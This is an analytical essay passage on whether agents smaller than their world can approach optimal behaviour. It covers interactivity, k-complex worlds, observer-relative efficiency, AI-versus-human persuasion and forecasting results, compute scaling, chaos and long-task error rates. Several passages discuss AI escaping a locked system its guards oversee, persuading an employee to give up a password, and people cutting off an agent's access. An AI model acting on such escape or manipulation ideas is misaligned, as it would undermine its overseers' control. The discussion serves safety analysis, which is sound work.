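Javed and Sutton's argument depends on facts about sensors and other agents. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues look for a limit that would hold for an agent of any size. Most work on reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment, so a designer can in principle enlarge the agent until its capacity exceeds the environment's. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as a program that the environment runs, which makes the agent part of the environment and always smaller than it.

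They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. With the right starting pattern, this rule can run any computer program. An agent in this world would be a finite patch of cells. Some cells would receive its observations, some would produce its actions and the rest would hold its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues use the example to show that worlds of this kind exist, not to suggest that anyone build an agent this way.

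Influence spreads by one cell at each step, so the colour of a cell one step from now depends on a square of 9 cells, and its colour two steps from now on a square of 25. Suppose an agent 1,000 cells wide and 1,000 high tries to predict exactly what its own patch will look like in 500 steps. The answer may depend on a square of 2,000 by 2,000 cells, and three million of those four million cells lie outside the agent.

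Doubling the agent's width and height gives it four million cells. The same prediction now involves five million cells outside the agent, which is one and a quarter times its size, down from three times. But if the agent's owner asks it to look 1,000 steps ahead, the ratio returns to three. Enlarging the agent therefore helps with a fixed prediction, but that advantage is lost if the task grows with the agent.

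This count is an upper limit on what the agent might have to know. If the surrounding cells are all white, one sentence describes millions of them, so a small agent can store an exact description of a region much larger than itself. The environment's size is a problem for the agent only where its surroundings have no short description and affect something it needs to predict.

An agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal memory, which is finite, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. An agent with ten binary memory cells, for example, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible internal states. If its input never changes, it has to return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and after that it repeats itself. Adding an eleventh cell doubles this limit, but no finite number of cells removes it.

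The result leaves open whether an agent needs any of the behaviour it cannot produce. Lewandowski and colleagues connect capacity to performance through a quantity they call interactivity. Let K(future) be the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and K(future | past) the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. Interactivity is

K(future) − K(future | past).

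If the future behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and 200 bits with the help of the past, interactivity is 800 bits. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its behaviour takes few bits to describe even from scratch. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because the past does not help predict the next toss.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity sets both upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity it can reach. They also prove that an agent that seeks a practical version of interactivity does worse than it could if it ever stops learning. These results apply at every size, but they concern an unusual goal. A purchasing agent that repeats the same order every Monday has very low interactivity, even if that order is the best possible one.

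Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain some level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with the same level or less, including behaviour that maximizes reward. If they are right, an agent of modest size could learn the best behaviour for any goal that does not demand much interactivity, which would count against the reply that the environment outgrows the agent.

Their experiment has no outside world, so the agent observes only its own actions. The agent's policy produces a stream of actions, and another part of the agent predicts them. The score compares the errors of a predictor frozen at the start with those of one that keeps learning. To score well, the policy has to produce actions that the frozen predictor gets wrong but that are regular enough for the other to learn.

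The team tried two kinds of network as the policy. In a deep linear network, each layer only adds up weighted inputs, so the whole stack can compute no more than a single layer could. A ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between layers, which makes it nonlinear and lets it represent far more complicated functions. The linear network kept up its score with actions that followed a slowly changing wave, while the ReLU network's score collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and deepening it helped a great deal.

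More capacity raised the score, as the theory predicts. But the network that could represent more functions did worse, so the problem was how it learned. The researchers link this to loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. A cheaper processor doesn't fix that by itself. The agent also observed only its own output, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard the outside world is.

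### How error falls in a big world

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attempt to define a big world, includes a measure of how much extra capacity helps an agent. It defines an agent's capacity, c, as the amount of information about the past that the agent can retain. The agent's error is how far its predictions fall short of those it could make with the full past, averaged over an unlimited time. In the paper, a world is k-complex if the lowest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/c^k.

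If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, but if k is ½, the same improvement takes a hundred times the capacity. Kumar and colleagues want researchers to test agents in worlds like these because the usual tests are too small. In those tests, which often reuse standard image datasets, the error falls so quickly that more capacity soon makes almost no difference.

They describe a k-complex world as one with no diminishing returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in capacity removes the same proportion of the remaining error. The absolute gains still shrink. If k is 1, the first tenfold increase cuts the error from 1 to 0.1, a gain of 0.9, and the second cuts it to 0.01, a gain of only 0.09.

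Kumar and colleagues used Rule 110 as an example. It is a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. On an infinite row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The researchers used a ring of 32 cells, showed the agent 16 of them, and trained neural networks to predict those 16 cells up to 16 steps ahead.

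The hidden cells can affect only the two cells at the edges of the agent's view one step ahead, but all 16 by eight steps ahead. The longer predictions were harder, and doubling a network's capacity roughly halved its error on them. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited capacity could work out the whole ring from its history, so the world in this small version is not truly beyond the agent.

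Under this definition of a big world, if the world stays fixed, the agent's error still falls toward zero as its capacity grows, though more slowly than on the usual tests. We can write the error as D/c^k, where c is the agent's capacity and D measures the difficulty of the world. If k is 1 and capacity doubles every 1.7 years, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chip performance per dollar, the error in a fixed world would halve every 1.7 years. To hold the error steady, D would have to double every 1.7 years too.

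The model better supports another part of the reply, the claim that a limited agent should never stop learning. A world with fixed rules can still seem to change if the agent has forgotten, or never saw, what would explain the change. Simon made a similar point in 1976 when he placed uncertainty in the observer's mind instead of in the outside world. Kumar and colleagues prove that an agent's error divides into two parts, one from useful information it forgot and the other from useful information it encountered but failed to take in. A purchasing agent with a full memory might forget an old supplier's late deliveries to record a new supplier's prices, and lacking either piece of information could cost the factory money.

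### The case that useful structure is simple

Opponents of this argument can accept that the world is too large for any agent ever to model completely, but they deny that an agent needs to. If a small part of the world, or a short summary of it, is enough for acting well, an agent with cheap computation will eventually have more than enough capacity to learn whatever matters.

Simon himself provided one of the best examples when he and three colleagues devised a rule for how much a factory should produce in each period. Since unsold goods carry over, every decision affects the later ones, and the general method for such problems takes far too much computation. Simon's group replaced the true costs with a quadratic function, a formula whose highest terms are squares. They could then prove that only the expected values of future quantities affect the best decision. If next month's sales are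 equally likely to be 80 or 120, the rule sets the same production as if they were equally likely to be 50 or 150, because the expected value is 100 in both cases.

A great deal of information about the future thus becomes irrelevant to the decision, and the computation becomes small. The rule is exactly optimal only in the simplified model. Simon warned that users have to check in each case whether the real costs are close enough to the quadratic ones. Where they are, the factory gets a good decision from a tiny fraction of the available facts. (Simon also held that many complex systems divide into parts that affect one another only weakly, which would help an agent in the same way.)

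In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram gives a more general reason to expect such shortcuts. He has long argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict them faster than by running them step by step. But these processes contain "pockets of reducibility" where a shortcut exists, and he suggests that our concepts correspond to these pockets. The concept of a big cat, for example, lets us say useful things about all big cats without following the atoms in any of them. Wolfram also allows that a network of such pockets can itself be irreducible, so his view is compatible with both sides.

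In machine learning, this optimism is called the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that deep networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If different networks do arrive at the same model, one explanation is that the world has an underlying structure small enough for them to learn. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, places this hypothesis and the big world hypothesis at opposite ends of a scale for how accurately we could simulate the world.

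Another explanation for the convergence is that the networks learned from similar data and share its gaps. Even a good statistical model of the world may not be good enough to act on. Jeen warns that a simulator learned from existing data is only approximately right and can be badly wrong about situations the data did not cover. An agent that searches hard for the best actions is likely to be drawn to such situations, because the simulator's mistakes can make bad actions look good. Convergence between networks therefore supports the simple-structure view only to the extent that their shared model is accurate where the agent uses it.

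The usual tests of continual learning also support this view. Kumar and colleagues complain that an agent can outgrow these tests by adding capacity, which makes them poor models of a big world. But the tests also show what happens when a task has little useful structure. Once the agent has learned that structure, it has slack capacity, meaning computing power left over after it has done the task as well as it usefully can. Jobs probably vary a great deal in whether they resemble these tests or Rule 110.

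### From a larger world to a worse choice

The reply works only if an agent smaller than its world must also stay far from the best action for its goal. A psychology experiment that Simon describes is a counterexample. Researchers showed people a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were of one kind and 30% of another, and paid them for correct predictions. Recording a million such symbols takes about 880,000 bits, even with the best compression. Yet a one-line program can follow the best policy, which is to predict the more common symbol every time and be right 70% of the time.

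Almost none of the participants did. They looked for patterns and predicted each symbol about as often as it appeared, so they were right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The sequence was far too large for anyone to represent, but its size did not cause their mistake.

More generally, suppose an agent's reward depends only on certain features of the world, and the way those features change and respond to the agent's actions doesn't depend on anything else. An agent that tracks only those features can then do as well as one that tracks everything, even if the rest of the world is infinite.

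Real tasks rarely meet this condition exactly, so the practical question is how much an agent loses by ignoring the rest. Suppose that tracking the weather on every delivery route would change one in fifty of the factory's orders, and that each changed order would be worth 10 more. By ignoring the weather, the agent loses an average of 0.2 per order. If a typical order is worth 96, that is a loss of about a fifth of one per cent for ignoring a very large part of the world.

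Ignoring the wrong thing can do far more harm. If a supplier's owner is secretly planning to close the business, that fact may matter more than everything in the catalogues. Sutton gave a similar example in the interview with Sequoia Capital. He had come to talk to investors, so what they were thinking mattered to him, and he could not learn that from any simulator. When a goal depends on other people's decisions, the relevant part of the world includes their minds, which may be at least as complex as the agent.

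An agent also has to learn which features matter, and which ones matter may change. The purchasing agent could reasonably ignore politics in a supplier's country for years, until a new tariff becomes the most important fact about the order. This is the best argument that the size of the world matters even when most of it is irrelevant at any given moment, and it implies that an agent should keep some capacity for learning. How far the agent falls short of the optimum still depends on how often such surprises occur and how quickly it adapts.

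A task can also be hard when its environment is small. A travelling salesman problem with a hundred cities involves only 4,950 distances, which any phone can store. This environment is far smaller than the agent, so the big world hypothesis doesn't explain the difficulty, which comes entirely from the number of possible routes. Simon's argument about combinations and the argument from the size of the world therefore apply to different tasks, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

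The gap persists as computation gets cheaper only if the part of the world that matters to the goal keeps growing, or if the agent keeps meeting new parts of it. Javed and Sutton give good reasons to expect this where other agents' decisions affect the result, or where better sensors reveal facts worth acting on. Neither condition applies much to an agent that orders the same forty parts for a factory from the same ten suppliers every year, at prices that seldom change. If that agent still misses the best plan, it is probably because there are too many combinations to check, and that number does not grow from year to year.

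## The view that advantage over people matters and optimality does not

A factory can do well with a purchasing agent that never finds the best plan. Suppose the factory takes in 100, spends 50 on parts and keeps 5 as profit after its other costs. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that its human buyer's plans cost 15% more than the best possible plan and the agent's cost 8% more. Switching to the agent then saves about 3 on parts, which raises the profit from 5 to about 8. The owner has little reason to mind that a perfect plan would save more.

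Those who hold the third position reason the same way about risk. An agent that can outplan everyone who might want to stop it endangers people even if its plans are far from optimal. The world may always be too large for the agent to master, as Javed and Sutton argue, but people have the same limitation.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this comparison precise in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on the website Arbital. He calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if it never makes a real error there that you could systematically predict. It is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as any strategy you can think of.

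Neither condition requires an optimal plan. A human buyer might think of a thousand of the 10^40 plans for the forty parts. If the agent's plan is reliably better than any the buyer can think of, the agent is instrumentally efficient relative to that buyer, even if there are billions of better plans that neither of them considered.

Yudkowsky's main example of epistemic efficiency is the stock market. The price of a heavily traded share can turn out to be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which prices will move 10% in the next month. His example of instrumental efficiency is chess. An amateur who sees a strong program make a strange move should conclude that the move is good, whereas a grandmaster with hours to think might find a real mistake. So the same program can be efficient relative to one person and not to another.

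The idea is useful in safety planning. If an AI is efficient relative to its guards, they cannot count on it to overlook a way out of a locked system that they have noticed themselves. But Yudkowsky knew of no agent that was instrumentally efficient relative to all people outside very limited domains. Companies are not efficient in this sense either, since investors can often see a company's mistake for years before the company corrects it.

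A commenter on the entry objects that few arguments about superintelligence need to assume efficiency, because the safety problem remains the same kind of problem when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. A respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. The objection seems right, and it makes the third position easier to defend. An agent that negotiates badly but finds software flaws faster than any defender isn't efficient relative to people, yet it could do them great harm.

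### Whether hard problems keep the lead small

One argument against one agent gaining a large lead over its rivals comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder so steeply that extra intelligence helps little. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, sets out the argument in steps. Most tasks that matter are this hard, so any agent can solve only small versions of them. The best agent can then solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals, so it earns only slightly more and has only slightly more effect on the world in the long run.

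Gwern disputes each step. The proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and most real problems are easier. Programs have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. An agent can also accept an approximate answer. By 2007, researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Or the agent's owner can change the problem, as warehouse operators do when they put barcodes on the floor for robots that cannot see as well as people.

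Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, so one agent can be far faster than another even when the work grows at the same steep rate for both. But where each part added to a problem doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more parts, so the faster agent will need a good approximation to get far ahead.

Naam applied his argument to AI systems that design other AI systems. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent. He adds that Naam's calculations hold the computing budget fixed, while a capable agent could obtain more computing power.

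Even a small lead on each task can have large effects. Gwern points out that shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so one that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes would have a major advantage. Small leads can also add up. He calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would score 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that is treated as the chance of winning each game, he finds, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

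The chess program benefits from repetition because it needs only three wins out of five. An agent with a 94% chance of success at each step would complete a twenty-step plan only 29% of the time if every step had to work. Repetition therefore favours the stronger agent when it can recover from failures, and works against it when a single failure ruins the plan.

### How much room there is above people

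An agent cannot outperform people by more than the gap between people and the optimum. If the factory's human buyer pays 1% more than the best plan costs, an agent can save the factory at most about 1%. The third position therefore depends on how far people are from the optimum, even though it does not depend on how far agents are from it.

In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace argued that the room above human performance, or headroom, may be small for some tasks. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, since a careful adult never loses, even to the most powerful computer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the argument to forecasting geopolitical events. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at this, particularly people working in teams with simple software tools. They made the same prediction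 about persuading people to act against their own interests.

These are useful tests because both skills would help an agent that wanted influence, and because people have measured both since then.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A program then matched each participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without saying which. The two exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

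The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. They chose the ten proposals, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
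|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any stage. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The most persuasive individual among all the laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect 4.0 points below the AI's.

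The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups the number of claims closely tracked how far people were persuaded. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

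For the third position, it hardly matters whether the AI won by arguing better or only by typing faster, because people cannot type 294 words in a second, and the person at the other end changes their mind either way. A stronger objection is that the debaters could not use prepared passages, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out. A team with a good library of arguments might have closed some of the gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor had teams with tools in mind for forecasting.

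In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

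Trained persuaders are therefore well below the limit of persuasion in short text conversations, contrary to the general claim that people are near it. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction still stands, because changing one's view of a policy or giving away part of a bonus is not clearly against one's interests.

### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of events such as a new restriction on data centres. Some earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters relied on events that had already happened. Metaculus distrusts these claims in its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, because information about the outcome can leak into what the AI reads. The Cup avoids this problem because participants make their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

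An AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In the spring, humans had taken the top two places. The margin was modest shortly before the end. On 20 August, the leading AI had 661 points and the best human had 621, according to a table in *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company.

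One win in the Cup is weak evidence of superiority over people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the contest has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus also compares AI systems with its Pro Forecasters, who are selected for their skill. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The Pros had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every AI system.

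So far, these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, because AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. The scores should stay close if both are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, but AI should soon pull ahead if it is still improving quickly. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. The limit is unknown outside a few fields such as weather, where chaos in the atmosphere prevents useful forecasts beyond about 15 days.

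An AI agent that forecasts only as well as the best people can still have a large practical advantage over them. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. At those prices, an agent could check thousands of its own plans for the price of one human forecast.

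### From winning a contest to steering the world

Forecasting contests score predictions about events that the forecasters do not control. To steer events, an agent has to know what would happen if it acted. The agent may want to know whether a supplier would deliver on time if the factory doubled its order. Past records can mislead the agent, because buyers tend to give large orders to suppliers who are already reliable.

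When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems, they were markedly worse at such conditional questions. The tests took place about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described the results. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top human forecasters. To measure how well AI predicts the effects of an action, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

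The persuasion experiments have a similar limit. Their participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for pay, whereas an agent trying to sway an electorate would first have to reach people and hold their attention. But some harmful plans require persuading only one person, such as an employee with a password, and an agent that could approach many employees might find one who gives in. The experiments did not test such requests, but among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

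The results also don't establish that an agent's lead grows with its computing power. The developer of the AI that won the Cup spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data, and beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding, the software that organizes a model's research and combines its forecasts, helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Adding more systems did not help by itself. A team of all 274 AI systems in the summer contest scored 12.08 points per question below the Pros, far worse than the ten best.

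In persuasion, the full-speed AI made three times as many claims as the slowed one, and its effect was 4.2 points larger. Across the groups, multiplying the number of claims by a given factor went with roughly the same gain each time. Another tripling would mean about 110 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every eight seconds. At that rate the limit would probably be the reader's attention, which cheaper computation doesn't expand. Cheaper computation could instead allow many more conversations with the same person, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of those conversations would add up.

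## How much performance extra computation buys

If computation gets a hundred times cheaper while tasks get a hundred times harder, agents could end up closer to the optimum, further from it, or at the same distance as before. The outcome depends on how fast performance improves with more computation, which varies greatly between kinds of task.

### A model of price and difficulty

A small invented model shows how price and difficulty trade off. An agent buys n units of computation at a price of c each. A perfect result is worth 1, and the agent's result falls short of it by a/n. Here a is the difficulty of the task, so a task with twice the a needs twice the computation to get equally close to perfect. After paying for its computation, the agent earns

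1 − a/n − c·n.

More computation (n) reduces the agent's shortfall from the optimum, a/n, but increases its computation cost, cn. The agent's reward minus this cost is highest at n = √(a/c), where the shortfall and the cost both equal √(a·c).

With a = 1 and c = 0.01, the agent buys 10 units and its gap is 0.1. If the price falls to a hundredth of that, it buys 100 units and the gap drops to 0.01. If the task then becomes a hundred times harder, the agent buys 1,000 units and the gap returns to 0.1. The agent now spends the same amount as it did at first and gets a hundred times as much computation, but it is no closer to the optimum.

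In oil exploration, computing power and the difficulty of the task grew together. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that BP's drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing. With computing held constant, the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. BP therefore needed about 2.1 times as much computing every year to keep its success rate steady. Even if chips improved by 49% a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports, BP's computing bill would grow by about 40% a year. Other oil companies showed quite different patterns, so these numbers describe only BP.

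The term a/n is the most doubtful part of the invented model because it assumes that doubling the computation always halves the shortfall. Thompson and colleagues studied five fields, including chess and weather forecasting, and found that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing.

### Looking further ahead

Planning by exhaustive search gains very little from a faster computer. In a game with 35 possible moves per turn, roughly the number in chess, a program that looks two turns ahead must examine 1,225 sequences of moves. Four turns take 1.5 million and six take 1.8 billion. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds about two turns of lookahead.

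A program can do better by pruning, or abandoning a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that refutes that line. If the program always examined the best move first, the number of positions it examined would grow only with the square root of the full count, and the same speed-up would add about four turns. No program can order its moves that well, because it would have to know the best move before searching for it.

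Those few turns can still decide a game. In records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results. A player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80% against them. If the relationship held over a thousandfold increase, the stronger program would score over 98%.

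Faster hardware probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in computer chess, because the software improved over the same decades. According to a study cited by Thompson and colleagues, a modern program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. Also, few practical tasks need exhaustive search. An agent can often accept an approximate answer, as Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, or divide the problem into subgoals to search separately.

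### Predicting a chaotic system

On some tasks, the agent is limited by imprecise information. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even an agent that knows the starting point almost exactly can soon no longer predict what happens.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes an idealized table where a ball bounces among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Two balls that start a tiny distance apart hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, and by the time they reach the next disk they are at least five times as far apart. After twelve bounces, a difference the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it completely.

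The number of predictable bounces therefore grows with the logarithm of the launcher's precision. If the launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error stays smaller than a disk's radius for three bounces. A launcher a thousand times more accurate extends this to seven bounces. A faster processor doesn't add any predictable bounces unless it helps someone build a better launcher. Quantum mechanics sets the final limit, because fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom would make its speed less certain.

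Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that in some domains even an agent with unlimited computing power could not do much better than people. These domains include detailed weather forecasts beyond about ten days and, more tentatively, some aspects of human behaviour. They say an agent may still predict averages, as a climate record does for the weather. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can take great skill, even though extra intelligence brings less and less benefit.

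Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that an agent may not need to predict a system to control it. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and repeatedly sending it up the same high-scoring ramp. A reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to go on.

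Another reply is that an agent with fast control can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and bring its path back to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the next nudge would correct it. The player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead.

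But the player has to keep nudging. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says an agent can no longer steer a chaotic system once it loses its connection to it, and another notes that opponents with faster feedback can cancel an agent's interventions. AI Impacts applies the limit to stories in which an AI changes one person's tone of voice and starts a chain of events that ends with machines able to kill everyone. No amount of computing would let an agent plan that whole chain at the first step. An agent that could watch events and intervene along the way would face a much easier problem, so these limits protect people most when they can cut off the agent's access.

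### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in AI weather models double every 33 to 37 hours. With a doubling time of 35 hours, a tenfold improvement in the starting measurements would extend a forecast by just under five days, and another tenfold improvement would add the same amount.

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. In physics-based simulations, the smallest errors grow fastest, because they start in small, rapid motions and spread to larger ones. Each improvement in precision then extends the forecast by less than the last, and no improvement can extend it past some finite limit. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits prediction more strictly than ordinary chaos does.

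*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. A 2019 study found that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend skilful forecasts to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. In some detailed simulations, the limit is 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

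Vonich and Hakim made much more accurate forecasts with GraphCast, an AI weather model, by adjusting the starting conditions for dates throughout 2020 until the forecast matched the actual weather. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and a subset of forecasts run with more precise arithmetic kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on weather that had not happened yet. Each adjustment took only about four hours on one graphics processor, so real forecasters are limited mainly by a lack of information about the atmosphere.

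Part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%.

AI models may not be able to measure the limit of the atmosphere's predictability at all. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors grew slowly in AI models but very rapidly in physics-based ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent AI models. A model that leaves out the fastest-growing errors could make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is.

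Leaving out small motions seems to improve the forecasts. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 1-hour version needs more computation than the 24-hour version because it takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3. They argue that the coarser version learns the average effect of small motions without the errors that come with them. Taking more steps also gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

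Weather forecasting also shows how wrong an estimate of difficulty can be. Before AI models, according to Thompson and colleagues, ten times the computing power improved a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree. By an older estimate, forecasting from past records alone would require 10^30 years of data, on the assumption that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today. AI models use neural networks, which learn general patterns instead. They train on about 40 years of data and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

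### Long tasks

On long tasks, small gains in accuracy can make a large difference. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing t steps is p^t. The length at which this chance falls to 50% is

ln 0.5 / ln p.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 steps at p = 0.999. This tenfold increase in length comes from a gain of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length to 138 steps, and raising it to 99.75% doubles it again. They point out that time horizons measured on software tasks could keep doubling in this way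 while the gains per step shrink.

To test the idea, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although no single turn was hard enough to need a larger model.

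The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and found that a model made more errors when its earlier answers contained errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but they too got worse when errors were added. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

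In another test, a model received many words at once and had to return the total. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could handle no more than six words. The table shows how many words some leading models of 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy when they reasoned first. The last column gives the error rate per step that would produce this result if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

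| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

At these rates, all four models would score above 99.8% on single steps. A test with a few hundred questions would hardly show a difference between them, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

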